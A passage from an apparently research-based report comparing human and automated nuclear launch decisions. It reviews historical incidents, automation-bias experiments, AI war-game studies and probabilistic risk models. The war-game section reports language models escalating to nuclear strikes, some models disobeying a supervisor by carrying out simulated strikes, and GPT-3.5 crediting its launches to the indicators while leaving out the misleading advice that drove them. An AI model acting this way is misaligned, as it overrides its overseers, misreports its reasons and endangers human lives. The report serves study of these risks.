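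Aegis could track an aircraft but not identify its type. Soon after the airliner took off, an operator queried its transponder, received a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and announced an F-14. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment set to the distance of the airport, which civilian and military planes shared. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the time zones were confusing and the flight was 27 minutes late.

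A petty officer then reported repeatedly, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. It was climbing, and his screen should have shown that. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, thought the most likely explanation was stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misperceive information that doesn't fit that expectation. The officer advising the captain passed the reports on without checking his own screen. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats and had less than a minute to make the final decision.

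The computer may have added to the confusion. Cox writes that Aegis adopted another ship's track number for the airliner and gave the old number to a US Navy jet descending far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, explores this swap as a possible cause of the altitude error. The swap could explain the answer the captain received, but it explains the petty officer's repeated reports less well if his screen showed a climb, as Crist believed.

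Another American ship, the less advanced USS Sides, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. Its commander, David Carlson, saw it climbing steadily and emitting no fighter radar. He pointed his missile radar at it, and it did not react as a fighter normally would. He correctly decided it was an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than he had.

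A computer's instructions would have determined whether it fired. If it could fire only at a descending target, it would not have shot at the airliner. If it could fire at any unidentified aircraft that left a military airfield, came within ten miles and did not respond to warnings, it would have fired. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the false altitude reports probably did not determine the decision to fire. If he was right, the crew was already following something close to the second rule. Crist, however, thought the last of those reports may have been pivotal.

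### Patriot in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for over 35 years, thought that much automation was reasonable for Safeguard's job. But Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where its rules worked poorly for ambiguous objects.

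During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, the targets the Army had sent it to stop. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted eight successes and a probable ninth. People could not have done this by hand because the missiles arrived too quickly.

But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 22 March, one battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the causes included the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and classification criteria so broad that a friendly aircraft could meet them. The Ministry of Defence also listed firing doctrine and crew training. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the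 system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that somebody would check again before the system could fire. About ten days later, radar interference created a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare for a possible attack. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode, and one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it. The human check failed because the officer misunderstood what his order would make the machine do.

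These two errors give very different failure rates when counted per engagement and per friendly flight. They made up 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. Because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a small chance of misclassifying each flight will produce a high proportion of shots at friendly aircraft.

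Hawley argues that people are poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, because they lose concentration and no longer know enough about the situation to step in. A general described the job to him as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the operators' skills had atrophied after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules on human control. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require better displays and training as well as a new rule.

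### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell about 9 percent below its opening level and recovered most of the loss, largely within half an hour. US regulators traced the fall to a program that a fund manager was using to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program set its selling pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Economists still dispute how much of the crash it caused.

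Each program could follow its instructions correctly and still help cause the crash. It happened too fast for people to resolve. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

### When automation does better

Automation did best where it had many chances to practise, where designers soon learned of its mistakes, where conditions stayed close to those it was built for, and where a single mistake was usually survivable. Waymo's driverless cars have all four advantages. They regularly encounter red-light runners and jaywalkers, engineers can study a sensor recording of every crash, and the company chooses which streets to serve. When the software cannot determine what to do, the car can usually slow down, and it can request advice from a remote employee.

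The airline industry can learn from an enormous number of flights, but the 737 MAX shows that feedback helps only if somebody acts on it in time. The Patriot missile system performed well against ballistic missiles but badly when many friendly aircraft were in the air. Traders had plenty of practice with automated programs and got fast feedback, but programs that worked well on their own interacted badly.

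Nuclear warning systems get some of the practice that makes automation reliable. Countries launch hundreds of rockets into space every year and also test missiles, so the sensors regularly detect real launches. Crews rehearse sending and checking nuclear launch orders, but the decision to launch lacks such practice because no government has ever had to decide whether to answer a nuclear attack.

Feedback on warnings is also quick, because a rocket's path soon shows where it is going, and within about half an hour everybody knows whether a missile has landed. Engineers can therefore measure false alarms, but they can't measure how often the system would miss a large attack, because there has never been one. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has therefore been false, which makes Patriot's problem with base rates even worse here. For launch decisions, designers would have to rely on simulations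 in which they decide what counts as the right answer.

The conditions a warning system faces are only partly predictable. Software can account for the positions of the sun and moon, but an attacker might blind satellites, jam radars or feed in false data. Few people stand to gain by fooling a driverless car. An automated launch system would also have to work in a crisis unlike the peacetime conditions in which engineers had tested it, perhaps against an enemy with a similar system. The two systems might then react to each other as the trading programs did, but there would be no exchange to halt them.

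A false warning is recoverable as long as somebody can still reject it, but the error becomes irreversible if software launches missiles automatically in response.

People lack these advantages too. So although the success of driverless cars is poor evidence that a computer should control launch, that doesn't mean a president would decide well. The Vincennes case suggests that trained people can badly misread good data when they expect an attack.

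The two arrangements do differ in what happens when people hesitate. In automatic mode, Patriot fired unless an operator stopped it, while in semi-automatic mode it fired only if an operator acted. If a president cannot make sense of a warning and does nothing, the missiles stay in their silos. A real attack could then destroy them, though submarines at sea would probably survive to retaliate.

Some of the most useful automation in these fields, such as ground-proximity alarms and the five-second trading pause, stops people or other machines from doing something dangerous. A nuclear equivalent would be software that withholds a warning when the raw sensor data do not support it. Like any added check, it could delay or hide the warning of a real attack, but it could not launch weapons.

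## Experiments on people and AI models in simulated crises

Researchers can't stage a real nuclear crisis to see whether people or computers make fewer mistakes, so they simulate one. Some experiments give people wrong advice from an AI to test how much protection a human decision-maker adds. Others put people or language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of a country and record whether they use nuclear weapons. These games mostly measure how willing the players are to escalate, not how often they make errors.

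### Catching a machine's mistake

An experiment for an undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's. They faced five possible North Korean attacks on the United States. For each one, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, but the experimenter had manipulated it.

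After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group saw the AI perform well every time, while another saw it fail badly once, when it rated a plainly calm crisis as very high risk. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
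|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% (4 of 44) |
| AI that had always performed well | 31.4% (11 of 35) |

The numbers of people are the only ones that fit both the percentages and the total of 113. With groups this small, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the top and bottom rows runs from about 5 to 41 percentage points. People probably deferred to the AI, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. No group in the experiment received the same bad advice from a human analyst, so the results can't show that people trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague.

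Human review still prevented most of the launches the AI recommended. A system that automatically followed the AI's recommendation would have launched every time, but about two thirds of the people who trusted the AI rejected its recommendation, as did nine in ten of those who had seen it fail. Human control also led to errors, since three people launched with no AI advice and no strong evidence of an attack.

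In this experiment, people were about three and a half times as likely to act on bad advice if the AI had a perfect record. At that rate, a more reliable system would have to cut false alarms by about 70 percent just to keep the risk of a mistaken launch the same. The American officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 knew their computers were unreliable, so they were more like the group that had seen the AI fail.

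Automation bias in a real crisis could be weaker than in this experiment, because leaders might check more carefully when millions of lives depend on the answer, and 68 percent of the participants had no significant expertise. It could also be stronger, because officers might have seen a system work well for years instead of four times, and the system might combine thousands of indicators that nobody could review in the time available.

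A single exposure to failure returned the launch rate to that of the group without AI. This resembles algorithm aversion, except that losing trust in the machine helped here. Showing operators simulated failures during training may be an easy way to reduce automation bias, though nobody knows how long the effect would last.

General knowledge of AI also seems to affect how much people rely on its advice, but the relationship is not linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with recommendations from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make an officer or a president more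 prone to automation bias.

Professional expertise does not fully solve the problem either. Drawing on evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work, Stein (2026) argues in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that even very accurate systems lead experts to verify less, consider fewer explanations and miss more errors. That fits what happened to Patriot crews in 2003.

### People in charge of a crisis

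Human war games provide a baseline for judging how AI models behave. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer's *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) reports a series of games in which 580 players worked in groups to manage a crisis between nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a group had a cyber exploit (a secret way to interfere with the enemy's nuclear command system) and whether its own system had a similar weakness.

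Schneider and her co-authors conclude that overconfidence in an exploit encouraged groups to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. These groups chose to escalate rather than reacting to a false alarm. Escalation in a similar game would therefore not be enough to distinguish a language model from human players.

Groups that feared for their command system did not rush to strike first, but they were more inclined to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate it. So people who have control may choose to give it up when they think an enemy could cut them off from their weapons. The same worry led to Perimeter.

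People's willingness to use nuclear weapons also depends on how the options are presented. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin 2026, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) describes a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults. Respondents imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They could continue the war, or end it sooner and without further American troop deaths by launching a nuclear strike on a major city. Some were told that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million.

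Support was 31.6 percent for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people and 27.6 percent for one that would kill 2 million. Slovic, a psychologist, calls this "psychic numbing", meaning that people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of deaths. When respondents later saw both options together, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 percent. But the share who wanted one strike or the other rose to 40 percent, apparently because 100,000 deaths looked moderate by comparison.

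Slovic and Lin argue that AI can amplify such errors of judgment even if a person makes every decision. Warnings, images and interpretations may arrive faster than anyone can digest them, and some will be false or lack context. In one of their examples, an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, but a worried official reads more into the movement than the evidence supports. Because people can make such errors even when the AI works correctly, Slovic and Lin want institutional safeguards against leaders' worst impulses as well as more accurate software.

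The survey supports the part of their argument about people. It involved no AI, so it doesn't show that AI makes the numbing worse. Software that prepares a president's options could plausibly make it worse by adding an extreme strike that makes a smaller one look reasonable. It could also list the expected deaths from each option and from using none of them, which might help, since direct comparison made respondents far less willing to kill 2 million people. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, is more pessimistic, suggesting that AI advice may push decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force.

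There may already have been a real case. Slovic and Lin link to a September 2026 CNN report on false AI intelligence about a Chinese ship, and *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) makes the claim in its title.

### Language models in command

In the first well-known experiments with language models, published in 2024 as *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated a world of eight countries. One of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta controlled all eight countries in each simulation, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university AI institute. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare.

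Max Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many points, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. This is one of the few studies in which people and models faced the same crisis, but the scenario included no nuclear options and the models are now very old.

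In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns.

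In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side launched a tactical nuclear strike, meaning a nuclear attack on a military target short of all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat to destroy cities, or worse | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
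| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return its forces to where they had started, in about 7 percent of decisions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models, but when there was a deadline it used them in every game and won six of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks safely restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. He admits that 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence. He also did not test the same scenarios with and without deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed to the change in behavior.

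Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found a far lower rate of nuclear use in a simpler test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered multiple-choice questions about what a country should do. The researchers asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

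GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap. The length of the games explains some of it. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and each turn gave both sides another chance to use a nuclear weapon. If each side had a 2 percent chance of using one on every turn, at least one side would do so in 47 percent of games. The actual figure was 95 percent, so something else about the games must also have encouraged nuclear use.

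### How the game shapes the result

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore usually have lost territory. Threats to destroy cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which made the first tactical strike more valuable. The models didn't receive the numbers assigned to the options, but they did receive the changes in territory that followed earlier moves.

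The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, backing down would make allies defect. In another, intelligence reports warned of an imminent nuclear attack, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and the prompt included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that uses nuclear weapons after reading this is close to following instructions. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same conditions, so the prompts did not dictate the outcome. One result from the scenario about allies supports him, since GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use. But the prompts and scoring could still have raised the rate of nuclear use for every model.

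The simulation also included random accidents. Whenever a model took an action at the nuclear level, even a public hint, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps more extreme, never a milder one. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. The model had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. The accidents don't show how often computers fail, because Payne set the probability himself.

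The players also had nothing real to lose. A model could use nuclear weapons and still win the game on territory, an outcome no actual leader could count on. The people in Schneider's war games and Slovic's survey did not face real consequences either, so this problem does not make the human results more trustworthy. Because it affects both groups, people and models should be compared only when they have played the same game, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players.

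Simulations have another weakness when a language model also decides what happens after each move. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that the model's wording determines both what a country attempts and what counts as having happened, so the model can cause escalation in its role as referee. Matlin would use such games to find faults in AI advisers, but not to inform military plans. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and argue that researchers do not yet know the source of the escalation. The scoring would be a good place to start looking for the source of Payne's 95 percent figure.

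By late 2026, newer models had replaced all those in these studies, and the few tests of the newer models are informal. In a November blog post, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 5.5 to lead a fictional country at war. An enemy battery was about to kill 1,000 of the country's civilians, and destroying it with a non-nuclear strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians.

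In Fitoussi's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in 27 of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were Chinese, 26 when they were Russian and none when they were American. The gap between the American trials and the others is too large to be chance. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern, so the finding may not apply even to other models from the same company and generation. Jensen and colleagues found a related effect in older models, which recommended nuclear threats or use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea but 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies, but it is harder to see what policy would explain Fitoussi's result.

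### Choosing to escalate and misreading the evidence

A computer that reports nonexistent missiles is unreliable in the ordinary sense. But when a model uses a nuclear weapon because it is losing territory, the choice could be terrible even though it may be based on a completely accurate assessment of the situation. More accurate sensors or better pattern recognition would not prevent it.

The Petrov-style experiment can separate these two problems because it recorded both an estimate of the risk and a decision. The experimenter also gave the task to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Given the same indicators, the two models estimated a higher risk than people did in three of the five crises, which suggests that they interpreted the evidence differently. GPT-3.5 also had a lower threshold for launching. It tended to launch when it estimated the chance of an attack at above about 54 percent, compared with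 about 61 percent for people and GPT-4. Both models are obsolete, but researchers could repeat the test on current ones.

Payne's games contained no false alarms. The models received accurate records of earlier moves but had no way to tell whether an opponent's escalation was accidental. Between 6 and 11 percent of each model's predictions of the opponent's next move fell far below the actual level of escalation. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was winning with two turns left when it made a kind of misjudgment that human leaders also make, taking GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

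Inconsistent answers are another form of unreliability. In the escalation scenarios, the models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack on some tries and a non-nuclear option on others. This is a problem whichever answer is right, because the country's situation had not changed. However, the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that makes models vary their answers. Engineers could make a system more repeatable, but it might then give the same bad advice every time. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

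A third problem is disobedience. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes work by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which some of the 12 models tested disobeyed a supervisor's orders by carrying out simulated nuclear strikes, which in a real force would be unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The public's belief is about mistaken launches, so most of the results from AI war games bear on it only indirectly. The computer in the British survey experiments had a fixed trigger and no discretion to escalate for advantage. If a government instead let a language model judge when an attack was serious enough to answer, the model might choose to launch when the leaders had meant it to wait, and that would also be a mistaken launch. The war games are a good argument against giving a model that discretion, but they are weak evidence about a simpler system that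 launches under a few strict conditions.

### A person in the loop

A person in the loop, who must approve any launch, is a partial safeguard against a machine's mistake. In the Petrov-style experiment, people stopped about two thirds of bad recommendations from an AI they trusted and about nine tenths from one they had seen fail. The exact figures cannot be assumed to hold in a command centre, but they strongly suggest that people do not simply obey machines and that a formal requirement for human approval is not enough.

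The protection depends on what the person can see. Participants in the experiment could see the 25 indicators, and NORAD's officers could compare a warning with sensor data. In a presentation, Lin (2025) asked what being "in the loop" would mean if the president's only information came from screens driven by GPT. The president could still reject a warning because it seemed politically implausible, as Petrov partly did, but would have no independent evidence to check it against. Lin also asked whether the commitment to human control covers the assessment of early warnings or only the final launch decision. If it covers only the launch decision, a government could automate the assessment without breaking its commitment, which would remove most of what makes the human check useful.

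Adding more people helps less than it would if their judgments were independent. If three officers in a row each had an independent 31 percent chance of accepting a false recommendation, all three would accept it only about 3 percent of the time. But officers who have worked with the same dependable system for years would probably all trust it, and each might take the previous officer's approval as confirmation. The chance that all three accept the recommendation could then be much closer to 31 percent than to 3 percent.

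A second AI system would not necessarily be an independent check either. When the fifth crisis included the misleading AI advice, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten trials and GPT-4 in four of ten, although neither had launched in that crisis without the advice. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 attributed the decision to the indicators and did not mention the advice. An officer reading those explanations would have seen two systems appear to agree, with no sign that one had copied the other.

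## Risk models that compare human and automated launch decisions

History gives a rough idea of how often serious false alarms occur. Because there are no mistaken launches on record, it provides little evidence of how likely leaders are to launch in response to a false alarm, or of how often an automated system would launch by mistake.

Engineers who build reactors and spacecraft also have to estimate the risk of accidents they have never seen. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of smaller events and estimates how likely each one is, in some cases by counting how often it has happened. Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the method is promising for nuclear deterrence but needs much more research.

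Counting past nuclear wars does not help much in estimating the risk of another. The only one was in 1945, and Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that the United States then had the only nuclear weapons and no retaliation to fear. The risk also changes with politics, and a count of wars leaves out near misses.

Baum and his co-authors describe a 2008 model by Martin Hellman of how a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 could lead to full-scale war. Hellman estimated that events capable of starting such a crisis happen 0.06 times a year, or three times in 50 years, and that one in three leads to a crisis. He put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent, and gave the same range for the chance that this grows into full-scale war. Multiplied together, these figures give a yearly risk between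 about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. This 25-fold range comes entirely from the last two steps, which have never happened.

### Human error probabilities

Human reliability analysis, the branch of risk assessment that deals with people, grew out of work on nuclear weapons. Alan Swain introduced its best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in 1962. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) reports that he and his colleagues at Sandia Laboratories collected data on human performance during the 1960s, mainly to make weapons assembly more reliable. They later adapted the method to nuclear power, and the final version appeared in 1983 as Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

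An analyst using THERP splits a job into steps and gives each a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person gets the step wrong on one occasion. The analyst then adjusts for conditions such as stress or badly designed controls, and combines the results. Boring gives probabilities ranging from 1 in 100,000 for the most reliable actions to 1 for certain failure. The probability for skilled actions is usually between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

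Stress can raise these figures a great deal. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for American nuclear regulators (Kelly and Boring, 2009), uses the term "stress cliff", which suggests a sudden drop in performance. For a skilled operator under extreme stress, the 1983 handbook multiplies the error probability of a step-by-step task by five and puts the chance of error in a task that requires diagnosis at about 25 percent.

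Turning a launch key is a step-by-step task, but deciding whether an alarm is real is closer to a diagnosis. Even so, 25 percent is probably too high an estimate of the chance that a leader acts on a false alarm. If a serious false alarm reached leaders every two years, that rate would produce a mistaken launch about once every eight years, yet early-warning radars have operated for more than sixty years without one. Leaders hear from officers who have already examined the alarm, and they can choose to do nothing, which is often not an option for someone running a reactor.

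THERP also has formulas for one person checking another. If the first person has failed, the chance that the second fails too is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*, where *k* is the second person's error probability when working alone and *a* is the degree of dependence between the two, from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for two officers who would each miss a mistake 1 time in 100 on their own.

| Dependence | Value of *a* | Chance the second officer fails after the first has failed | Chance both fail |
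|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 0.05 | 6% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 15% | about 1 in 660 |
| High | 0.5 | 50.5% | about 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

When two officers' errors are highly dependent, adding the second officer only halves the error rate. Officers with the same training and screens, like those who shared exam answers at Malmstrom, are unlikely to err independently.

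The values of *a* in the table have little evidence behind them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that Swain's team documented no basis for them and that analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park calculated the dependence between pairs of actions by student operators on a reactor simulator. For the eight pairs they list, dependence ranged from 20 to 100 percent. These estimates are very rough because each relies on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and any pair that never failed together would have scored zero. They also describe one person doing two tasks rather than two people checking each other.

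Tests of the method as a whole have been moderately encouraging. In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 British assessors to use THERP or one of two other methods to estimate error rates that the researchers already knew. About 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy may be enough to find the weakest step in a reactor procedure, but for a launch decision it would mean that the true error rate behind an estimate of 1 percent could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent. Since those tests, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has compiled human error data from many studies to support a newer method.

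The method works best on tasks that analysts can watch. Bott used it in *A Human Reliability Analysis of a Nuclear Explosives Dismantlement* to study how technicians take weapons apart at the Pantex plant in Texas, where analysts could film the work and try out possible mistakes by hand. Analysts can't film a president's decision to launch or try out the possible mistakes in it.

The US military's official reliability figure for its launch crews is the chance that they receive a valid launch order and carry it out, according to Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). This measures how well crews meet the "always" requirement, but it is the wrong measure for comparing human and automated launch decisions, because a crew that would also obey a false order could get a perfect score.

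People who favour automation sometimes point out how many accidents involve human error. Kelly and Boring list figures of 90 percent for accidents at sea, 60 to 87 percent for airlines and 65 percent for commercial nuclear power. These figures are shares of accidents, so they don't measure how often people make errors. If ships' machinery never failed, the human share would rise to 100 percent even though the crews were no worse than before. Kelly and Boring add that latent errors, such as design faults that nobody notices for years, contribute at least as much to accidents as mistakes made on the spot. Designers of an automated launch system could still make latent errors, even with no operator to make mistakes on the spot.

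### Models of accidental nuclear war

In the 1980s, missiles with short flight times raised fears that leaders could not tell a false alarm from a real attack in time. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from warning to launch. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning. Using NORAD's data, they estimated that under this policy there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

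Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) explain in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that Wallace and his co-authors estimated the chance of an unresolved alarm that might put a leader under great pressure to launch. That estimate does not mean that half of all long crises would end in nuclear war, and it does not cover how often crises happen.

The estimated risk depends heavily on how much time officers have to resolve an alarm. Barrett and colleagues, following the earlier model, assume that the share of alarms still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time needed to resolve one. If *y* is 3.5 minutes, the middle of their range, about 6 percent are unresolved after 10 minutes and 0.3 percent after 20. If a crisis lasts 30 days and one country has alarms at a rate of 255 a year, the highest in NORAD's figures, the chance that at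 least one alarm outlasts the available time is about 70 percent if leaders have 10 minutes and 7 percent if they have 20.

Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely the United States or Russia is to launch on a false alarm in a given year. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to such a launch. In calm periods, a false alarm leads to a launch only if it is serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers promote it to a missile attack conference, and the leader orders a launch. In a crisis, an ordinary alarm can also reach the leader if nobody resolves it in time. The researchers ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range.

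| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms in each country | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences in each country | 0 or 2 a year | NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983 |
| US-Russian crises | 0 to 0.06 a year, most likely 0.02 | Cuba as the one clear case in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuba |
| Chance that leaders launch on an alarm that reaches them in calm times | Average of 1 in 3 | One case without a launch, the Norwegian rocket |
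| Chance that leaders launch on one in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 1, average of 1 in 2 | No cases |

The model's average estimate was a 2 percent chance of a mistaken launch each year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent. Assuming that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times lowered the average to 1 percent, with an interval from 0.001 to 5 percent. The model also included nuclear terrorism that a government mistakes for an attack by the other side, but this added little to the estimated risk.

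The last two inputs in the table matter most for comparing people with machines, but they are based on almost no data. With no cases to go on, Barrett and colleagues treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. One case without a launch lowers the average from a half to a third. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used his nuclear terminal during the Norwegian rocket alarm. If he is right, the only case drops out and the estimated chance of a launch rises back to a half, even though the incident was less serious than believed.

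Similarly, when the researchers lowered the number of false alarms in the model, the risk fell proportionally less than the number of alarms, because fewer alarms also meant fewer examples of officers rejecting one.

Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are too high, but that the model may still underestimate the risk because it leaves out many ways things could go wrong. They advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges than to particular figures. They also assumed that the Russian system works much like the American one. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions, this assumption probably exaggerated the Soviet share of the risk.

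The absence of a mistaken launch does little to narrow the range. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one rule out only rates above about 8 percent a year, with 95 percent confidence.

Other estimates are similar in size but do not all cover the same causes. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds* (2013) estimated the probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 percent, counting crises, accidents and conventional wars that might have escalated. At a constant rate, that is about 1 percent a year or more. Hellman also estimated about 1 percent a year from all causes. The median in the main version of Barrett and colleagues' model is 0.9 percent a year, but it covers only launches in response to a false alarm. If both this figure and Hellman's were right, almost no risk would remain for deliberate war. These two estimates are also not independent, because Barrett and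 colleagues took their rate of crises from Hellman.

Five years later, Baum and Barrett worked with de Neufville on a broader model. They mapped 14 ways a nuclear war could start and listed 60 historical incidents, but declined to estimate probabilities because they thought it would take "considerable guesswork". Experts still disagree about whether any of the incidents since 1945 came close to nuclear war.

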